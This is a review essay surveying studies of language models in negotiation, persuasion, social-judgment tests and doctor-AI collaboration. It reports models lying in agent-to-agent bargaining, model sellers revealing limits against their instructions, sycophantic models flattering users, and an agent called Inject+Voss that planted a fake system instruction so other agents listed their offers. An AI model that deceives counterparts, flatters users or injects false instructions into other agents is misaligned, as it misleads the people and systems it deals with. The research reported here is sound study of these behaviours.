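In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected negotiations between people and used them to train programs. Programs that only imitated the conversations settled too easily. The programs did much better when the researchers trained them to get a good deal and had them choose replies with that aim. But aiming for a good deal tended to make their messages less like normal human language, a problem Lewis and colleagues left for later work.

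*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a negotiation program with two parts. One part chose a move, such as proposing $50, and the other put it into words. The researchers could then improve the strategy through reinforcement learning without spoiling the language. People who evaluated the system found its bargaining more human-like than that of earlier programs. Cicero later separated planning from writing in a similar way.

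Some of the smaller general-purpose models give value away when they negotiate. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers could agree on any price from $225,000 to about $235,000. People settled near the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini drifted to $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, which left the seller with no gain from the deal. Several of the model sellers also revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, although their instructions forbade it.

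The paper also criticises the model buyers for opening at $225,000. That seems unfair, because no buyer could have got a better price and it was the sellers who bargained badly.

### Bargaining with business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with trained people, using exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school. Students bargained with GPT-5 by text for up to six rounds, and neither side could see the other's limits.

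In the first exercise, the two sides haggled over the price of a property. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint gain on average, and the students took the rest. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and it is hard to tell how much of its lead came from that role without knowing how two students would have split the gain in the same exercise.

In the second exercise, the students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with several terms, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. The students, who had just had extra teaching on this kind of negotiation, took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%. That difference could easily be chance in 40 negotiations.

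Zhu and colleagues also measured how much joint gain pairs within each group created. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum on another job-offer exercise, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 96% and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. A scaffold that made the model track the other side's interests and plan each round raised Claude's figure to 90% but barely changed GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have gained little because its developer had already trained it to reason. Copies of one model may also cooperate easily because they think alike, as copies of DORA did in Diplomacy.

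Deception was common when models bargained with each other. Language models acting as judges found lies in about 34% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. The side that lied more tended to take a slightly larger share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied about twice as often when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

None of the students was a professional negotiator, but Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Uta Herbst and Sabine Schwarz, which found that trained students at this level do about as well as professionals. If that is right, GPT-5 may be close to professional standard in short, text-based exercises. Professionals also prepare for weeks, deal with the same people repeatedly and choose whom to bargain with, which these exercises did not test.

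Language models and people can earn similar amounts while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games in separate groups and earned similar totals. The models made cautious offers and accepted most offers they received, while people made concessions they thought were fair. Statistical programs built for the game earned the most, with aggressive offers that other players often rejected. An agent that accepts most offers may do well against similar agents but badly against one of those programs.

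### When agents bargain with agents

In February 2025 a team led by MIT researchers held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for language models to negotiate with each other (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The models bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job, in a total of 180,098 negotiations. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly the model would push its own interests.

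Warm agents earned less per deal than cold ones, but they earned more overall because they reached more deals. Suppose, hypothetically, that each negotiation is worth 100 points. A warm agent that reaches a deal in 90% of them and gets 48 points per deal would average about 43 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reaches a deal in 75% and gets 52 points per deal would average 39.

Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, and in haggling over price they also claimed more overall. An agent can combine dominance with building rapport. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport above all and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible. It did well on nearly every measure. Another agent, told to be ruthless and ignore fairness, lost many deals because the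 other agents walked away.

These results are correlations, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways too. The final ranking also counted how satisfied the other agent was, which favours warmth. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal.

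Before it bargained, the overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned in writing about its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. This is standard textbook advice, and the model could follow it before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Its method therefore came from human writing about negotiation, with reasoning added so that the model would apply it.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, did well with a trick that would probably fail against any person. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list its offers from first to last, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many agents complied. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only negotiations between agents, so their results show what works against language models of early 2025, but not whether any of the agents could outbargain a skilled person.

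### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week-long market in December 2025, in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents based on Claude posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

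Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The company also ran three other versions of the market whose trades nobody carried out. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. For example, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

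People with the weaker agent hardly noticed, and rated their deals as just as fair as those with the stronger agent did. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They could see all four sets of results, far more than a negotiator normally sees. If people cannot tell a good agent from a weak one even with that much information, customer satisfaction will be a poor guide to how well these systems bargain.

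Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by the sellers who gave them. A modest effect could easily go undetected in a market of 69 colleagues, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the MIT results.

A stronger model does not always get a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between a supplier and a buyer. When the retail price doubled, leaving more to share, the smaller models gave the buyer a larger part of the gain, while the strongest model's split stayed about the same. The paper concludes that a buyer who pays for a more capable model may get a more balanced deal instead of a better one. Neither this study nor Anthropic's had people negotiate the same deals, so both compare models only with each other.

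### Persuasion against champions and professionals

Persuasion is easier to measure than negotiation because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or a language model that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. For comparison, others had a neutral chat about something else.

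The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the neutral chat.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | Lead of the language models (points) |
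|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did better than the models' average. The best, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with about 13.9 for the models in the same experiments.

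The coaching was meant to give the debaters feedback they had never had on how much they persuaded people. For eight hours, 43 of them could see the effect of each of their past conversations, practise against the AI, and read what it would have said in their place. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. Eight hours is short, but it was enough to make them argue differently, with about 54% more factual claims per conversation.

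The final experiment measured donations, which are stronger evidence than ratings of arguments because people give up their own money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence.

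Canvassers get quicker feedback than most experts because they see at once whether someone gives, and those in the study's earlier experiment had typically had about 10,000 conversations. But canvassers normally talk to people in person, so in Hogarth's terms they had learned in one setting and were tested in another, text chat. The result shows that Claude is better at raising small sums by text chat, but not who would do better on a doorstep or when asking for a monthly donation.

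Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### More facts, or a better reading of the person?

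The models' advantage seems to come mainly from giving more information faster. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points. With these limits, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated the limited models' arguments as much weaker, but their ratings of how understood they felt fell only about half as much.

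The groups that made more claims changed more minds, whether they were human or AI. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Success at persuasion is therefore not evidence of sound judgment about the subject.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Going by the increase Hackenburg and colleagues report, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, and they still tied with slowed-down models that made 12. The models' conversations were also longer, at about six exchanges instead of five. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or paid closer attention to the listener, but the experiment doesn't show which.

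The study also provides little evidence of how well the models could persuade by reading people, because the researchers told them to rely on information. That strategy had worked best in an earlier experiment, so the prompt gave the models a lesson from real outcomes that they had not necessarily learned from text. The researchers do not describe training any of the models on whether people changed their minds.

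For donations, the explanation is less certain. The researchers did not test a slowed-down Claude against the canvassers, and earlier work had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Donors rated Claude above the canvassers on everything from facts to empathy, but this may only mean that people think well of whoever persuaded them.

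## Do high scores on tests of social judgment show social skill?

Language models score higher than most people on written tests of social judgment, but those tests mainly measure whether someone knows the approved answer. Predicting what people did in experiments is a better test, and one model has often done that more reliably than experts. But those predictions are about how groups respond on average, so they don't show that a model can tell what a particular person is thinking. Models also tend to tell users they are right in conversation.

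Most of the models in these studies are chatbots from 2023 to 2025, trained first on text and then partly on human ratings. None of the studies describes training a model on how social situations turned out.

### A question and its key

A colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the praise for it. What would be his most effective reaction? The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* gives this example from an emotional intelligence test, with four options:

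- argue with the colleague
- talk to his superior
- silently resent the colleague
- steal an idea back

According to the answer key, Michael should talk to his superior. Management books and advice columns recommend much the same thing and warn against sulking and revenge. A model trained on them can find the answer without knowing anything about Michael's office. But if his superior is a close friend of the colleague, complaining might make things worse. The key can't account for that, because Michael is fictional and there is no real outcome to check.

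Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests of this kind. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests.

| What the test asks for | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best way to handle an upsetting situation | Expert opinion | 78% | 52% |
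| The emotion someone is feeling, or its cause | A theory of what causes each emotion | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions someone is feeling | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Ways to think about a setback at work | A list of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| A response to someone else's emotion at work | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Only the first key is purely a consensus key, but none of the five records whether a response worked.

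The models' lead was widest on the last two tests, where the comparison is also least fair. Those tests asked people what they would think or do themselves, while Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct answer. Someone who knows that brooding is unhealthy may still admit that she would brood, but a model has no such habit to report. On the test about setbacks, people scored 56%, and random guessing would have scored 50%.

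The people were also mostly students and online workers, not counsellors or mediators. New groups of British and American adults later averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which were shortened.

The models scored 75% on the conflict test, which has 20 questions and five strategies, including collaboration, compromise, avoidance and competition. Each strategy is correct in four questions, so always choosing collaboration would score 20%. The models could therefore often tell which strategy suited the situation, at least according to the theory, and were not just picking the kindest option.

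ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, with answer keys, and on average people found them about as hard as the originals. But people scored 47% on its version of the two-emotions test, compared with 68% on the original. On several questions, few people chose the answer ChatGPT-4 marked as correct. The questions may have been difficult or the key may have been wrong, and it is hard to tell which without a real person's feelings to check against.

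### Agreeing with 109 consultants

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on twelve awkward situations at work. For each situation, the test-taker picks the best and the worst of four responses. Each correct choice earns a point, and picking the worst response as the best, or the best as the worst, loses one. The maximum score is 24. The answer key came from the ratings of 109 team-development consultants with an average of almost 16 years' experience.

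| Test-taker | Average score (maximum 24) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| 276 applicants for pilot jobs | 14.2 |
| Google Gemini | 13.9 |

The first three chatbots did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. The applicants were 18 to 29 years old. Applicants like them do better on such tests than the general public, but they are not experts on teamwork.

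The answer key was not public, so the chatbots are unlikely to have memorised it. But a model trained on many writers should be good at reproducing the average opinion of many consultants. It might match that average more closely than a typical consultant, for the same reason that the pooled judgment of Goldberg's psychologists was more accurate than that of most individual members of the group. Mittelstädt and colleagues did not have individual consultants take the test, so their results don't show whether a chatbot outperforms an expert.

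The chatbots also shared some mistakes with each other. In one situation, none of them found the best response in any of ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. Their ratings mostly agreed more closely with each other's than with the consultants', so asking a second chatbot is a weak check on the first.

In people, scores on tests of social judgment predict job performance. Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that this may not hold for chatbots. A model may have learned what consultants recommend without gaining the patience or tact that people with that knowledge usually have.

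The consultants' judgments also reflect Western norms, so a high score may be a poor guide to how a chatbot's advice would work elsewhere.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas rarely have an outcome that settles who was right, so researchers ask people which advice they prefer. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a study in which Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The 900 raters, recruited online, found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

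The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a quick reader may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly answer this objection in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Their raters included people recruited online, business students, and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They used 20 dilemmas that appeared in the column after GPT-4's release, whereas some of Dillion's dilemmas may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make their styles more alike.

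The raters did not know who had written each answer. They rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48. When they had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

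In a follow-up with 642 people, those who saw both answers without labels preferred GPT-4's in about 54% of cases, while those who saw labels showing the source preferred it in about 47%.

Readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a respected columnist's, but this doesn't show that it would have helped the letter-writers as much. As with persuasion, people may judge advice partly by how well it is written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

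An early version of ChatGPT also failed a basic test of consistency. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that it argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the wording of the question, and that its advice still influenced the people who read it.

### Keeping track of what others know

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and feel. In a typical test, a woman picks up a closed biscuit tin that contains sewing thread, and the test-taker has to say that she thinks there are biscuits inside.

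In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know a relevant fact. The faux pas test was the only one on which LLaMA2 did better than people.

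The researchers then changed how likely it was that the speaker knew the fact, and found that both models' results had been misleading. LLaMA2 had scored higher than GPT-4 despite its weaker understanding, seemingly because it was biased towards assuming that speakers were ignorant, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT-4 could make the right inference but avoided committing to it in its answers.

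In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the tests could make earlier models fail. He was responding to a claim that models had reached the level of nine-year-old children. In one variation, the container is transparent, so the woman in the example would see the thread, but models often failed to take this into account. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found that models often missed the common-sense step that someone who sees a transparent container knows what it holds, so the mistake is as much about perception as about belief.

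Memorised answers may explain why models did better on the original tasks, which were probably in GPT-4's training data, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Street, Siy and colleagues avoided this problem in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) by writing new questions. These used statements such as "I think that you believe that she knows", nested up to six levels deep. GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them at the sixth level. People find such long chains hard to hold in memory, so GPT-4's advantage there may be weak evidence of insight into others.

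The published results on altered tasks come from models that developers have since replaced. Current models, which are trained to reason step by step, probably solve the version with the transparent container. But Ullman's examples have been online since February 2023, so a model that solves them now may have learned the answers in training. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test both models and people on new variations.

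A model that relied on patterns in language might still have theory of mind. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a hypothesis that children develop this ability partly by hearing how people talk about thoughts and beliefs. If text prediction alone could account for people's answers on these tests, that would support the hypothesis.

### Predicting what people did

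Unlike the emotional intelligence tests, an experiment records how real people responded. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer had GPT-4 predict the results of a wide range of social science experiments. Such an experiment might test which of several messages most increases support for a policy.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of experimental effects, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorized their results.

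As in prognosis, though, a model can rank effects correctly but misjudge their sizes. Such predictions would help a campaign choose the best message, but not decide whether that message was worth the money.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 experiments that economists ran in real-world settings. This is weaker evidence, because the experiments came from well-known papers that were probably in the training data. Journals also tend to publish experiments that worked, so someone who always predicted the result the researchers hoped for might also do well. Accuracy was lower on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are the subjects closest to everyday social judgment.

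In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues made a much broader claim, that such models could predict human behaviour in "any experiment expressible in language". Critics have questioned the team's methods and what exactly the models are predicting.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested the same general ability in neuroscience in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Test-takers see two versions of a paper's summary, the published one and one with a changed result, such as "decreases" in place of "increases", and pick the real one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the models beat the experts by a large margin. For one set of 100 cases, 171 neuroscientists judged three cases each.

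A model can do this task by choosing the version to which it assigns the higher probability as text, so the test measures almost directly what imitation teaches. The correct version reports a real finding, but the altered version changes only the result, which may then fit awkwardly with the rest of the summary. A model may therefore detect the alteration without being able to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The cases also ranged from cells to behaviour, so many of them probably fell outside a given neuroscientist's specialty.

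### When the user wants to be right

A neutral narrator asks the question about Michael. A chatbot user in Michael's position tells only his own side and often hopes to hear that he is right. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that models affirm users' actions more often than other people do.

In experiments, people who read or took part in a conversation with a flattering model were less willing to repair a conflict than people whose model did not flatter. The difference was 28% with hypothetical conversations and 10% with live ones. Some users may have been right not to apologise, but the flattering model also seemed less likely to encourage users to consider the other person's point of view.

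Since the comparison model was also an AI, the results suggest that language models can give more balanced advice. They may be able to state the norm and still not follow it, like the poker models that explained a fold and then raised. Training on human ratings could easily cause this. Participants trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again, so training on such reactions will probably produce more flattery. The users' feedback is misleading in Hogarth's sense, because someone who never apologises doesn't find out how an apology would have been received.

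### Which results count as transferable judgment

The predictions of unpublished experiments come closest to showing social skill. They involve real outcomes, a comparison with experts and many different subjects, and GPT-4 had no published results to copy. But a model can predict that a message will persuade most people without being able to predict whether it will persuade Michael's boss. Luo's test also uses real findings, though they are not about social life. The high scores on emotional intelligence and teamwork tests don't show social skill, because the answer keys contain no outcomes. They do suggest that a model can tell someone new to an office what its consultants would advise.

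A more direct test of social skill would start with a recorded conversation between two people. Afterwards, each of them would privately write down what they had been thinking at several points. A model, a stranger and a close friend would try to infer those thoughts from the transcript. People do not always report honestly, but the answer key would at least come from the person who had the thoughts.

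## Do experts judge better with a language model's help?

People who can consult a language model usually judge better than people who can't. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with the AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. A physician using a model may therefore judge better than physicians without one, but worse than the model alone.

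The main cause seems to be that people can't tell when the model is right. They reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, and where feedback is weak they seldom find out about either mistake.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Augmentation means a person with an AI system does better than the person alone. Synergy means the two together do better than either alone.

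Suppose a physician alone would diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly and a model alone would diagnose 85, with both right about 60 of them. Only the model is right about another 25, only the physician about 10, and neither about the remaining five. The physician's accuracy with the model's help then depends on how the physician handles the 35 patients that only one of the two would diagnose correctly.

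| What the physician does about those 35 patients | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Takes the model's answer 60% of the time, whether or not it is right | 79 |
| Always takes the model's answer | 85 |
| Takes 80% of the good advice and rejects 80% of the bad | 88 |
| Always picks the right answer | 95 |

The second row shows augmentation without synergy. The physician correctly diagnoses nine more patients with the model's help, but six patients would have been better off if the physician had copied the model.

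A doctor's scepticism is not enough to make her and the model more accurate together than either would be alone. If she rejects a tenth of the model's good advice, she misdiagnoses 2.5 patients whom the model would have diagnosed correctly. She then has to correct more than a quarter of the model's mistakes to be more accurate than the model alone.

Whether a model improves an expert's judgment is still the more useful test where the model can't work alone. For example, the law may require a physician to decide, or the model may depend on a physician to examine the patient.

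### The average over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. They measured effects in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23.

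One study used the same design for three tasks. The table shows two of them, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with AI did better than either did alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. Weak feedback could cause both problems. Travellers rarely learn which hotel reviews were fake, for example, while a birdwatcher can check a guess in a field guide.

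Part of the shortfall may be statistical. Every measured score includes some luck, so using the higher of two scores as the benchmark tends to set the benchmark too high. This makes synergy look rarer than it is, but is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for only generative AI, using 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

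AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the update probably contains some errors. But its results agree with those of the earlier analysis, even though the two cover almost entirely different studies. More capable models have evidently not made synergy common.

### A good assistant and a bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a language model could improve people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online predicted six numbers for the end of the year, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble and the number of commercial flights in operation. Each person had one of three chatbots:

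- **A good assistant.** This was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster.
- **A poor assistant.** This was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often things usually happen.
- **A control.** This was an older, weaker model with instructions to give no forecasts.

People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the poor assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between these two groups was not significant. But when the researchers asked the assistants directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, the good assistant's answer was 20% too high and the poor assistant's was 471% too high.

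Much of this odd result comes from a single question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Even then, the poor assistant helped. Most participants probably had little idea how many flights there are in a day, so any assistant that gave a number of roughly the right size could have prevented wild guesses. Someone who already knows the subject would gain less from this.

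The experiment therefore supports the view that a language model's help improves ordinary people's forecasts, though the comparison group used a weak chatbot rather than having no help. GPT-4 Turbo had learned from text and human ratings, and it could not search the web in this experiment. The experiment doesn't show what a skilled forecaster would gain. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters, so it is harder to say whether a professional can still improve on their forecasts.

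### Backing ventures and running shops

A business forecast is a good test of synergy because the outcome is public and nobody has to rate the reasoning. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and models rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money when the people and models ranked them. Their final totals ranged from $10 to about $482,000.

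The table gives each forecaster's rank correlation with the final results, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Best of three investors with MBAs | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor and Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, combined | 0.77 |

Csaszar and colleagues averaged the investor's ranking with the model's after both were complete. The combined ranking was much better than the investor's alone but worse than the model's alone. Because the investor never saw the model's reasons and could not argue with them, the result doesn't show how well the two would do if they worked together.

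They conclude that choosing the single best model is better than averaging. But they identified the best of 20 models only after they knew the outcomes. The average model scored about 0.51, and the Claude models, which do well on most other tests, ranked near the bottom. In a second set of 26 projects, the models' ranking was only moderately similar to their ranking in the first set. A firm that had to choose a model in advance might well have picked a weaker one, and an investor's opinion could have improved that model's judgments.

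Gemini's lead over the best investor was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The results don't establish what reinforcement learning added to imitation either, because the version of Grok 4 that reasons before answering did far better than the version that doesn't, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary one.

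Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some an adviser based on GPT-4, which the owners could message on WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did roughly 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did roughly 8% worse.

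One explanation the researchers considered is that the struggling owners asked about harder problems. Another possibility is that the stronger owners were better at recognising which suggestions suited their shop. If so, a model's advice helps most when people already have good judgment, which limits its value in fields where few people do.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Several randomised trials in medicine have compared physicians with a model, physicians without one, and the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. Blinded physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

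In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 92 physicians on what to do next for a patient, for example after a scan shows a spot on the lung. Such questions often have no single right answer, so panels of five experts decided which answers earned points.

In later trials, physicians had more preparation or a better tool. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a 70-clinician trial of a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration.

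| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, United States | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| What to do next, United States | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis after AI training, Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Diagnosis with the collaborative version | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so scores are comparable only within a row. The model improved physicians' scores significantly in every trial but the first, where the 95% interval for the gain ran from −4 to 8 points. No trial found synergy. The second came closest, as physicians with GPT-4 matched GPT-4 alone.

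However, that second trial used a weak standard to score answers. The scoring measured agreement with experts, didn't penalize wrong answers, and may have favored longer ones. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model made them stop and consider the patient's circumstances, but it may just have led them to write more.

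The model's lead when working alone in the first trial also needs qualifying, because the researchers had refined its instructions in advance, while most of the physicians used such tools less than once a week and got no training. Clinicians had also written up the cases neatly. Even so, many physicians had a better answer available and did not use it. They may have asked poor questions, or stuck to their first impression when GPT-4 disagreed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody tested these explanations.

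Both groups in the Pakistan trial had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model among trained physicians, not the effect of training. Its gain of more than 27 points, compared with two among the American physicians, therefore doesn't show that training solves the problem. The physicians in Pakistan without the model also scored much lower than the Americans had, which left more room for improvement, and the model was newer. The trained physicians who could use the model still scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

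All these models learned from text and human ratings. None of the trial reports describes training a model on what happened to patients, or on whether its advice improved a physician's decision.

### Clinics and patients

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that worked with OpenAI. Penda had earlier tried decision trees, but they could not cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw. Its next tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at key points in a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, so that it interrupted the clinician only when something seemed seriously wrong.

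The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. Clinicians at first left more than a third of the red warnings unresolved, but that fell to about a fifth after Penda coached them and tracked their responses. The study is some of the best evidence that a model can improve care, but the error rates are based on other physicians' opinions of the notes. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported having recovered.

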